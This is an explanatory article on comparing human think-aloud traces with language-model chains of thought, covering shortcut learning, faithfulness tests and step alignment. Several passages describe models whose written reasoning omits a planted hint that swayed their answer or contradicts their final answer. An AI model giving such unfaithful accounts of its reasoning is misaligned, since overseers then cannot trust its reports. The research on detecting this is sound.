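# Comparing Human and Model Reasoning on the Same Item: When the Right Answer Hides Unsound Reasoning

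## What is being compared, and why is the right answer not enough?

Comparing human and model reasoning on the same item is a method from cognitive science and AI evaluation. Researchers give the same question to people and to a language model (a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text), collect a record of each one's reasoning, and look at where the records match and differ. The answer alone reveals little about the reasoning behind it, because two solvers can agree on every answer in a test even if one works the problems out and the other relies on something unrelated to the problems.

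An item is one question, puzzle or case, given in the same form to everyone who attempts it. Its label is the solver's final answer or verdict, which a marker scores without regard to how the solver reached it. A trace is any record of reasoning on the item, such as a think-aloud, in which a person says whatever comes to mind while solving, or a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Whether either kind of trace reflects what produced the answer is a separate, harder question. A rationale is a reason or rule that someone offers in support of an answer, and it need not describe how they reached it.

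### The 24 puzzle

In an invented example, three solvers answer the item "Can 1, 3, 6 and 9 make 24, each used once?" They may add, subtract, multiply and divide. All three give the correct label, "yes".

- Person H, thinking aloud, tries 9 + 6 = 15, gives up on it, and then finds 9 − 1 = 8, 6 − 3 = 3, 8 × 3 = 24.
- Model A writes 9 ÷ 3 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4, 4 × 6 = 24.
- Model B writes 3 + 1 = 4, 4 × 6 = 24, and never uses the 9.

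A marker who sees only the labels gives all three full marks, though B has not earned them. B's arithmetic is correct, but the item asks for all four numbers, and B shows only that three of them make 24. B's trace does not show that a solution with the 9 also exists, so judging by the trace, B's label is right by luck.

Reasoning is sound when its steps are correct and together support the answer. B's steps are correct, but together they don't support the answer. The false start doesn't make H's reasoning unsound, because 9 + 6 = 15 is true, H dropped it, and no later step depends on it.

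*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, uses "valid" for much the same property and scores it in two ways. A checker passes or fails each step of a trace. The step validity rate is the share of steps that pass. The verified solution rate is stricter, scoring a trace 1 if every step passes and 0 if any step fails. Both are averaged over all the items in a test. If the checker looks only at arithmetic, B gets 1 on both. If it also checks whether the final step has used all four numbers, B's second step fails, and the scores fall to 0.5 and 0. So how well these scores measure soundness depends on how fully the checker tests what the item requires.

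### Shortcuts before language models

Researchers worried about models reaching right answers for bad reasons before chains of thought existed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases from image and text classifiers and treated them as one problem. Some image classifiers seemed to recognise cows well but failed on cows away from grassland, because they had relied largely on the grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from each hospital's pneumonia rate. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, could beat chance at picking out the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". The essay *AI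 now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a similar case, in which a skin-cancer classifier treated a ruler in the photograph as an important cue because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one.

Each of these systems used a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test items by relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task in general.

A toy case from Geirhos and colleagues shows how ordinary testing can miss an unsound rule. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot separate these rules, because all three give the right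 answer every time. The network's accuracy fell to random guessing only when location stopped predicting shape, which showed that it had learned to go by location.

People tend to skip this check because they assume that a system that performs like a person must work like one. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption" and illustrate it with an anecdote about rats in a maze. The rats learned to run the maze by smelling the paint, though they appeared to be telling similar colours apart, which would have been surprising given rats' eyesight.

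An image classifier typically outputs only a label, so researchers have to infer its rule by altering the pictures. Language models write out their steps, so people can read them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper on locating mistakes in model reasoning, points out that written reasoning can contain invalid steps and still end in a correct answer.

Small models can often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It counts the reasoning behind a correct answer as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. By that count, flawed reasoning lay behind 50% of the correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% from Llama-3-8B and 69% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen did worst despite being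 a relatively strong model, possibly because it writes longer chains of reasoning, with more places to go wrong. If so, a terse model can look sounder on this measure simply because it shows less of its reasoning. The percentages also depend on the cut-off, and they don't show how often this happens in the much larger leading models of 2026.

How much a right answer reveals about reasoning depends on the item as much as on the model. Nwadike and colleagues quote a question from a common-sense test: Sammy wanted to go to where the people were, so where might he go? A strong association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the correct option, "populated areas", without any chain of steps. Other items can be answered by recalling a definition. If an item's text was in the training data, recall may also be enough, even if its designers meant it as a hard problem. In all these cases,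 the right answer is very little evidence of reasoning.

One proposal is to grade claims about reasoning by the evidence offered for them. The lowest grade is for accuracy alone, which is all that most headline benchmark results offer. Printing the reasoning traces without testing them is a little better, but still weak. A stronger claim requires checking the steps and, where possible, testing whether changing a step changes the answer.

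### Soundness and resemblance

B's trace is unsound, and it also looks nothing like H's. These are separate criticisms, because a trace can be sound or unsound whether or not it resembles H's. The puzzle allows examples of all four combinations.

| | Shares steps with H | Shares no steps with H |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A model writes 9 − 1 = 8, 6 − 3 = 3, 8 × 3 = 24 | Model A |
| Unsound | A model writes 9 − 1 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24, and leaves out the 6 | Model B |

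People forget the lower left cell. Its trace repeats two of H's lines word for word, while A repeats none, so scoring models by closeness to H would rank that trace above A, even though A is the one that solved the puzzle. Scoring by closeness to a sound model is no safer, because B repeats two of A's three lines and omits only the line that uses the 9.

Reasoning can easily be both human-like and unsound outside arithmetic too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an imaginary student, Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote the night before a multiple-choice exam and does better than Alice, who spent weeks trying to understand the subject. Bob's method is thoroughly human, but it would fail him on an essay question. A model that copied Bob would score high on resemblance to human reasoning and do well on the exam, but it would also have his weakness. A human trace is therefore useful for comparison,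 but not as the standard for sound reasoning.

To say that a trace is not human-like, a researcher needs traces from several people and some idea of how much those people differ. A differs from H, but H is one person, and many people might start by dividing 9 by 3. Dropping a number, as B does, is also a common human mistake.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the examples of a student who cheats and performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics and performs badly.

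A correct label is a measure of performance, and the shortcut cases show that performance can overstate competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) stresses the reverse error, in which a difference in behaviour comes from the test conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at tracking which verb goes with which noun in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Both groups in the original study saw the same sentences, but the conditions differed so much that they were not given the same item in any useful sense.

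Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model doesn't need a human strategy to be competent, and call the contrary view "mechanistic chauvinism". Competence depends on whether the model's method carries over to new cases. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if people use a different method, whereas a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table. They accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a standard that a system must meet before it is credited with a capacity, even though human thought is the only undisputed example of reasoning in language and models learn from human text.

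That seems right about soundness, but resemblance to human reasoning still matters in a smaller way. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the rules that people and models gave for visual puzzles, and found that models' correct answers rested on rules the puzzle designers had not intended more often than people's did. They note that an unintended rule is not incorrect if it fits the demonstrations. They argue that the difference still matters, partly because a model that shares people's abstractions can explain itself to them and may generalise in ways they would expect. If the aim is discovery, such as finding new patterns in protein sequences, an unfamiliar approach may be preferable.

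The two questions also invite opposite mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues, with the rats in mind, recommend never crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This is good advice for testing, but as a default verdict it leads to what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), following Millière and Rathkopf, describes as anthropocentric bias, which is dismissing a capacity because it does not look human or holding models to standards that people would not meet either. An example is concluding that A cannot do arithmetic because its trace differs from H's. The opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, such as assuming from B's tidy working that B checked all four numbers, as a careful person would.

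### Agreement beyond chance

For free-form text, people usually judge which traces are sound or which kind of rule a rationale expresses. Raters may disagree, so studies report how much their raters agree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If nearly all the traces in a set are sound, two raters who hardly read them and write "sound" most of the time will agree on most of them.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each handed out verdicts at random, at his or her own usual rate. Then

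$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The value is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 traces and agree on 88.

| Set of 100 traces | Both say "sound" | Both say "unsound" | Raters differ | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | 84 | 4 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
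| Evenly mixed | 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

In the first set, each rater says "sound" 90 times (the 12 disagreements split evenly), so expected chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. In the second set, each rater says "sound" 50 times, so expected chance agreement is 0.50 and the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.76.

Beger and colleagues had four annotators independently sort 192 rules into categories. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a mean kappa of 0.70. A kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is commonly called "substantial", but these cut-offs are based on little more than opinion, and kappa also depends on the number of categories and how evenly the cases are spread across them. Even a high kappa doesn't mean the raters are right, because they may all make the same mistakes.

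Researchers can also compute kappa between a person and a model, treating the two as raters of the same items. The result depends heavily on what they compare. Suppose H, A and B each label the same hundred 24 puzzles, some of them impossible, and get every label right. Kappa between any two of them is 1, even if B ignored a number every time.

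## How far can each trace be trusted as a record of reasoning?

Model A's three lines on the 24 puzzle are sound, but they may not explain its answer, because A may have been on course to answer "yes" before it wrote any arithmetic. H's spoken steps may not show how H found the answer either. H might have noticed that 8 × 3 makes 24, worked backwards, and then spoken the steps in a tidier order. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether it does.

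Psychologists were debating how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking long before language models existed. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) distinguishes two ways a spoken trace can fail. It is reactive if speaking changes the thinking, and nonveridical if it leaves out thoughts the speaker had or adds thoughts the speaker didn't have.

### Speaking while solving

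*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) is the standard defence of spoken traces. At the time, many psychologists dismissed what people said about their own thinking as introspection, which might suggest ideas but could never test them. Yet the same psychologists accepted other spoken responses, such as a "yes" or a recalled syllable, as hard data. Ericsson and Simon proposed to treat a think-aloud as one more measurement. An experimenter who records one needs a theory of how people produce speech, just as an experimenter who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance.

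Their theory centres on short-term memory, which holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to. People can report only what enters it. When someone multiplies 17 by 45 mentally, short-term memory may hold at various points the 45, the 17, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, so the person could mention any of these. When the same person adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

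How much speaking disturbs the thinking then depends on how much extra work the words require.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices something already in verbal form | Saying digits while adding them | None on the course of thought |
| 2 | Puts something non-verbal into words | Naming the parts of a mental image | Some slowing |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | May change the thinking itself |

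Asking people to explain their reasoning belongs to Level 3, because explaining a step makes them attend to more than they otherwise would. Researchers who want a faithful trace should therefore ask people to say what comes to mind without asking them to explain it.

Ericsson and Simon asked what could have produced a verbal report, rather than assuming it was accurate. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and the person says "yes", the answer is poor evidence, because the person could give it without remembering anything about the solution. If the person says unprompted that they were first trying to get X, the remark is much harder to explain unless they had X in mind. By this standard, H's "9 + 6 = 15" is good evidence that H tried that sum, because nobody asked about it and it doesn't help to justify the answer.

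With practice, a person's trace includes fewer steps. Once a process becomes automatic, its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can't report them. The process also typically becomes about ten times faster. Ericsson and Simon compare this to a computer running a compiled program instead of interpreting it line by line.

This matters when comparing a human trace with a model's. Suppose H had said only "9 minus 1, 6 minus 3, done". The multiplication is missing from the trace, but H may simply know that 8 × 3 is 24. If a model writes out the product, its trace has a line that H's lacks, but that difference doesn't show that H skipped a step or reasoned less carefully.

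### Explaining afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced their response, of the response itself, or of the effect of one on the other. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that when people explain their responses anyway, they rely on their existing theories about what would plausibly cause them.

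The most telling evidence is that, in a variety of settings, people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. If people could detect the causes by introspection, they should have had an advantage. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between the two pairs of researchers as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become.

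They disagree less than this suggests. Ericsson and Simon accepted that some reports were inaccurate. They argued that the experimenters had asked for information that people had never attended to and so had to infer. Many experimenters also waited until the end of a long session to ask a general question, such as "How did you do these tasks?" People can answer that from what they know about how such tasks ought to go.

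The reply supports the use of think-alouds but limits what they can show. Even a perfect think-aloud will omit an influence that never enters a person's attention. Someone might favour an answer because of its position in a list, fail to notice this, and sincerely report only the considerations they noticed. A human trace can therefore hide a shortcut just as a model's can. A good think-aloud is strong evidence of what a person attended to, but much weaker evidence of everything that caused the answer.

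Russo and colleagues measured how much a trace changes when people give it after solving a problem instead of during it. They gave 24 students four tasks: mentally adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, picking the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices). Depending on the task, students worked silently, thought aloud, or reported their thoughts right after each problem.

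Students solving Raven's matrices made an average of 17.7 statements when they thought aloud, but only 4.6 when they reported afterwards with just their own answer in view, which looks like forgetting. On addition problems, students made more statements when they reported afterwards with the original problem in view (13.3 on average) than when they thought aloud (10.1). The extra statements could be thoughts they had no time to voice while adding, but Russo and colleagues suspect that students reconstructed some of them from the problem in front of them. The researchers can't be sure, because there is no perfect record of the students' thinking to check either kind of report against.

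### Does speaking change performance?

The same experiment also showed problems with thinking aloud. Compared with silence, it raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy on addition by 14 points. It had no significant effect on accuracy in the other two tasks. Correct answers also took longer, with times rising from 33.8 to 41.2 seconds for gambles and from 14.2 to 20.4 seconds for anagrams.

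The drop in accuracy on addition made sense, since the task already fills short-term memory with partial sums. But Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that thinking aloud would not affect performance on the gambles and might affect it on Raven's matrices, where people have to turn shapes into words. The opposite happened. Russo and colleagues speculate that students who knew someone would hear their working did the tedious multiplication properly instead of taking shortcuts. If so, their traces could accurately record what they did on that occasion but not how they would have reasoned alone. Each accuracy figure comes from 270 trials by only six students, so the exact sizes of the changes deserve little weight.

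Larger samples are more reassuring. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which automated the analysis of speech about the 24 puzzle, included a group of 60 people who worked silently. They solved 53% of their trials, against 49% for people thinking aloud on the same problems, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Silent solvers took 117.7 seconds on average and speakers took 125.1. The same problems were hard for both groups, with accuracy by problem correlating at 0.79 between them, about as well as between two halves of the speaking group (0.83).

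So speaking aloud slows people slightly and may make them slightly less accurate, but it doesn't change which of these puzzles they find hard. This doesn't show that people take the same steps when speaking as when silent, because two groups could search in different ways and still struggle with the same puzzles. Many trials also produce no usable trace. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 trials because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task.

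A meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes performance. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did improve it, which fits the distinction Ericsson and Simon drew. Still, an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions, like the two that Russo and colleagues found. They advised adding a silent group to each study, which seems right for any new kind of item.

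### How well speech predicts a choice

If spoken reasoning reflects people's later choices, it should help predict them. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, tested this with one of the largest think-aloud datasets so far, 44,038 transcripts each paired with a choice in risky decision-making. People spoke while deciding, and language models analysed the transcripts to predict their choices. The predictions beat those of classic cognitive models and neural networks. The approach also generalised across people with only a few examples, and the transcripts steered language models towards more human-like reasoning.

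*Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a sense of the size of the effect. In its smaller experiment, 72 undergraduates made 19 choices between two gambles, thinking aloud before pressing a button. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices when given the question and the transcript, and 51.1%, about chance, when given the question alone.

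People often announce their decision along with their reasons. If someone says "I'll take the sure 3,000, I hate risk", a model can predict the choice from the first half of the sentence and ignore the reason. The comparison with older theories is also uneven, because prospect theory, the best-known account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, has to predict the choice without access to what the person says. High accuracy shows that the speech contains information about the choice, but the stated reason could still be a rationalisation. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it is hard to separate what the words mean from the thinking behind them.

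*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem. For each of 72 people, the researchers had a language model write small programs that take in the details of two gambles and output a choice. The language model received only the person's past choices in one condition, and think-aloud transcripts as well in the other. The researchers then scored the programs on ten further choices. The programs had no transcripts of those ten choices, so they couldn't score well by copying a decision the person had announced.

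Access to speech improved the score for 59.7% of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4% of them, the best program belonged to a different family when speech was included. Many programs shifted from comparing the two options' values directly to first combining the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. This is better evidence that speech reveals something about how people choose. However, about two in five people showed no improvement, and Xie, Jagadish and colleagues don't report how often the family would change between two runs without speech, so some of the 69.4% may be noise.

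Written explanations pose the same problem more acutely. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) describes a study in which 86 people chose between lotteries and, after each of 20 choices, wrote how and why they had made it. A language model then searched these explanations for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding losses or preferring a sure outcome. The reasons it found pointed to the person's choice about 95% of the time.

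The 95% match is impressive as evidence that a language model can read explanations, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are true. People wrote them after choosing, and people justifying a choice tend to give reasons in its favour. The match could still be 95% if Nisbett and Wilson were right that such reports are plausible reconstructions.

Fuławka and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the reasons from some choices to predict other choices for which they supplied no report. Accuracy ranged from 65.1% to 76.8%, depending on how they grouped people and problems. Reasons taken from the reports did as well as reasons inferred from the choices alone, or up to 3.5 percentage points better. So the explanations add some predictive information, but far less than the 95% might suggest. The researchers also caution that people's explanations after a choice can differ from what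 they were thinking when they made it.

### Testing a chain of thought

Ericsson and Simon's theory is about human short-term memory, so it doesn't support treating a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. A language model writes its chain one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain can be working material as well as a record. Writing out the steps is usually meant to improve a model's answer, whereas such reactivity is a defect when the method is used with people.

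Researchers do have one large advantage with models. They can rerun a model on the same item, change one thing, and see what happens to the answer, whereas a person who has seen the item once can't go back to not having seen it.

One such test adds a hint to the questions. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then repeats them with a note that a professor favours option C. The model switches to C on 60 of them. Its chain of thought mentions the professor in 12 of those 60 cases, so it acknowledges the hint 20% of the time. The researcher also needs to rerun the questions without the note, since a model's answers can vary between runs. If 10 answers change to C anyway, the note accounts for only about 50 of the switches, and the acknowledgement rate is closer to 24%.

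Testing chains with planted hints is close to the method behind Nisbett and Wilson's argument, which was to find something that influences the response and then check whether the explanation mentions it. If the answers follow the hint and the chains leave it out, the chains are unfaithful in at least that respect. A chain that mentions the hint could still omit other influences. The rate at which chains omit planted hints also doesn't measure how often they omit influences on ordinary items.

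Another test edits the chain and lets the model continue from there. For example, the first line of A's solution could be changed to 9 ÷ 3 = 2. If the model then writes 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 × 6 = 18 and looks for another route, the altered line has affected what follows. If it writes the same sums, ends at 18 and still answers "yes", the answer evidently doesn't depend on the chain in the way it appears to. The model might also keep its answer because it noticed the error and corrected it, so a count of unchanged answers understates how much the chain matters.

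The researcher can instead cut the chain short and ask for the answer at once. An unchanged answer suggests that the missing lines weren't needed, at least for that item. This test works poorly on the yes-or-no form of the 24 puzzle, because a guess has a good chance of being right. Asking for the full expression that makes 24 would be more informative.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used causal analysis to study how the instruction, the reasoning and the answer are related. Ideally the instruction leads to the reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the answer. They found that language models often depart from this pattern. The answer may instead depend on a spurious correlation, and it may be inconsistent with the reasoning, as when the reasoning ends at 18 but the answer is "yes".

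Bao and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt strengthened the ideal pattern. Two common forms of further training, on example answers and on human ratings of answers, weakened it. Making the model larger was not enough to strengthen it. The paper appeared in January 2025, so its findings come from models well behind the leading ones of 2026 and may not hold for models since trained specifically to reason in text.

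A loose link between chain and answer also makes it harder to interpret the evidence about small models, whose correct answers came with flawed reasoning at least half the time. A model may follow a flawed chain and reach the right answer by luck, or it may reach the answer in some other way and write a flawed chain that has little effect on it. The chain looks the same in both cases, and only a test like editing the chain can distinguish them.

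Some developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought. A summary might omit false starts, merge steps or hide gaps, and a step-by-step comparison needs those details. Outsiders who have only the summary also can't edit or cut the original chain, though they can still plant hints in the question.

### A model in the role of a student

People's spoken traces and models' written ones also differ in style, which is easy to mistake for a difference in reasoning. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 utterances from ten students who thought aloud while solving problems about quantities in chemical reactions. At each step, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next utterance. They gave it either only the student's previous utterance or that utterance plus the problem, the student's earlier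 entries and the tutoring software's feedback.

To compare the model's utterance with the student's real one, Borchers and colleagues converted each into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean was 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the longer one. Both are low, but it's hard to judge how low because Borchers and colleagues don't report how similar two students would be at the same step. Many utterances are so short that another student might not match them well either.

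Their measure of coherence is easier to interpret because it has a human baseline. They compared each utterance with the context before it, and the model's utterances were closer to that context than the students' were, by 0.22 with the short context and 0.44 with the longer one. Where a student said only "Two atoms", the model output an introduction followed by a multi-step solution. Where a student said "Let's get the second hint", the model again explained the whole solution. Some of the gap may come from length, since an utterance that restates the problem will resemble it.

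The model also overestimated the students' chance of getting the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69% with the short context and 83% with the longer one, but the students got only about 36% of steps right. Borchers and colleagues found the same overestimation and excess coherence in a smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B.

The study asked GPT-4.1 to imitate a novice, so it tests how well the model simulates a student, not how the model solves problems itself. A model could imitate a struggling student badly and still solve the chemistry by steps much like a good student's. The study also used deliberately minimal prompts and a narrow sample of ten students in one subject.

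The study is still a good reason not to judge a trace's faithfulness by its length or tidiness. Borchers and colleagues attribute the polish of model traces to training on expert-written solutions and to models lacking the memory limits that break up human speech. A person who says "Two atoms" may be voicing only part of a longer train of thought, while a model's fluent paragraph may include steps that had no effect on its answer.

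### What matching traces can claim

Suppose H and a model both produce 9 − 1 = 8, 6 − 3 = 3 and 8 × 3 = 24. The two texts are enough to show that H and the model express the same reasoning. To claim that they also reached the answer by the same steps, a researcher needs evidence that the steps in each text led to its answer.

H's trace is more trustworthy because H spoke while solving, without leading questions, and because silent solvers perform much the same on the item. For the model, the researcher could change the 8 to a 7 and check whether the later lines and the answer change too. Even if both traces pass these checks, the agreement between them covers only the steps. H may recall 8 × 3 from school while the model computes it quite differently, and neither trace would show this.

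A mismatch between the traces needs the same caution. H may have taken a step without noticing it, so that it appears only in the model's trace, and a summary of the model's chain may have omitted a false start that the model shared with H.

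## How can two traces be aligned step by step?

Trace alignment matches the steps of one trace to those of another and leaves a gap wherever a step has no match. The traces from models A and B on the 24 puzzle are easy to align because two of A's three lines also appear in B's trace.

| Trace | Step | Step | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| B | gap | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 |

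Both traces are short, typed and divided into lines, but H's began as a recording with pauses and half-finished sums. Before matching the traces, researchers have to give H and the models the same item, transcribe the speech, cut each trace into steps and describe the steps in shared terms. At every stage, they can introduce a false difference in reasoning or lose a real one.

### From a recording to a list of steps

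People and models first need to attempt the same item under the same instructions. In Wurgaft and colleagues' study of the 24 puzzle, each person did two practice puzzles, repeating them until they were right, and then had three minutes for each of ten more. Every 20 seconds, software checked for speech and prompted anyone who had gone quiet to say more. People entered their solutions with on-screen buttons. If a solution was wrong, they saw an error message and could carry on.

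A model that receives the puzzle as a single question and answers once has a different task, even with the same four numbers. If B had worked in that software, it would have received feedback that its solution was wrong and might then have found one that used the 9. A fairer comparison would give the model the same feedback or end the human trace at the first submitted solution.

Some format instructions make a model's trace easy to divide into steps. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, a test of financial reasoning, told models to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, asked for three to six steps of one sentence each. Such instructions would be a bad idea for a person thinking aloud, because speaking in numbered sentences comes close to explaining. Researchers therefore have to find the steps in speech afterwards.

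The next step is transcription, for which Wurgaft and colleagues used Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Whisper often outputs stock phrases such as "Thank you" when a recording is silent, so they discarded transcripts that contained only such phrases and had a language model check the rest for relevant content. Small transcription errors can still make correct arithmetic look wrong. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", H's correct 9 + 6 = 15 becomes 9 + 6 = 50 in the transcript.

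Cutting the traces into steps is harder, because solvers put different amounts of work into a step. Suppose a model writes (9 − 1) × (6 − 3) = 24 on one line. It has done the same calculation as H, but in one step instead of three, so matching whole steps leaves at least two of H's steps unmatched.

One remedy for uneven steps is to split them into the smallest possible pieces. Revalor and colleagues have a second language model break each step into simple facts. In their example, a step that gives the internal dimensions of a matchbox becomes three facts, one each for length, width and height. The pieces are more even in size, but splitting changes how much each original step counts in the comparison. Two traces that agree on the matchbox's dimensions now share three facts, but agreeing that a nickel fits inside it adds only one.

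A simpler approach is to cut traces by a fixed rule. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) split traces at line breaks and then again within lines. They caution that cutting a trace differently can change their measurements of it even though its logic stays the same.

### Choosing a vocabulary

Coders then replace the wording of each step with a code from a shared vocabulary, so that "nine take away one" and "9 − 1 = 8" count as the same step. The vocabulary can be very general. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, use 20 activities for mathematics, including "Formulate Strategy", "Simplify Expression" and "Check Validity". They observe that a solution using substitution and one using direct computation may go through the same sequence of activities. In their method, a language model assigns the codes.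 They designed it to compare a model in training with a stronger "teacher" model, not with people.

Once the steps have codes, the simplest way to compare two lists is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be the codes in one trace and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the codes in the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ steps of one and the first $j$ steps of the other. Then

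$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,j-1) + [h_i \neq a_j] \end{cases}$$

with $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$. The first two options leave a step without a partner, at a cost of 1. The third pairs two steps, at a cost of 0 if their codes agree and 1 if they don't. A computer fills in the values from the start of the traces to the end, and $D(m,n)$ is the answer. Dividing it by the length of the longer trace gives a value from 0 to 1.

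H has three productive steps, not counting its false start. The table gives the distances between H, A and B under three vocabularies, from most to least detailed.

| What the code records | H | A | B | H to A | H to B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and numbers | 9−1, 6−3, 8×3 | 9÷3, 3+1, 4×6 | 3+1, 4×6 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Operation only | −, −, × | ÷, +, × | +, × | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
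| That a calculation took place | c, c, c | c, c, c | c, c | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the most detailed codes, turning H's list into A's takes three substitutions, and turning it into B's takes two substitutions and a deletion. Both distances are the maximum of 3, so a researcher can't use distance from H alone to tell the sound model from the unsound one. Keeping H's false start doesn't help, because both distances become 4 out of 4. A and B differ by a single deletion, even though only one of them solved the puzzle.

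Recording only the type of operation still gives a tie. The coarsest vocabulary puts A closer to H than B is, but only because B wrote fewer lines. A model that wrote three false sums would be at distance 0 from H under these codes.

Charging differently for mismatches doesn't break the tie between A and B either. Lee and colleagues don't allow substitutions. Where a step has no identical partner, they pair it with a "no-move" symbol at a cost of 1. They then compute a fitness score,

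$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost if no step had a partner}}$$

With the detailed codes, the alignment cost is 6 out of 6 for H and A and 5 out of 5 for H and B, so both pairs have a fitness of 0. For A and B, the cost is 1 out of 5, so the fitness is 0.8.

### When a step is missing

A gap in an alignment may mean that the solver skipped a step, took it without stating it, or included it in a larger step that the coder didn't split. The step may also have been lost from the transcript.

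Suppose a third model, C, writes only 9 − 1 = 8 and 8 × 3 = 24. These steps don't show where the 3 came from. It could be the 3 the puzzle supplied, in which case C never used the 6, or C could have worked out 6 − 3 = 3 without writing it down, in which case it used all four numbers, as H did.

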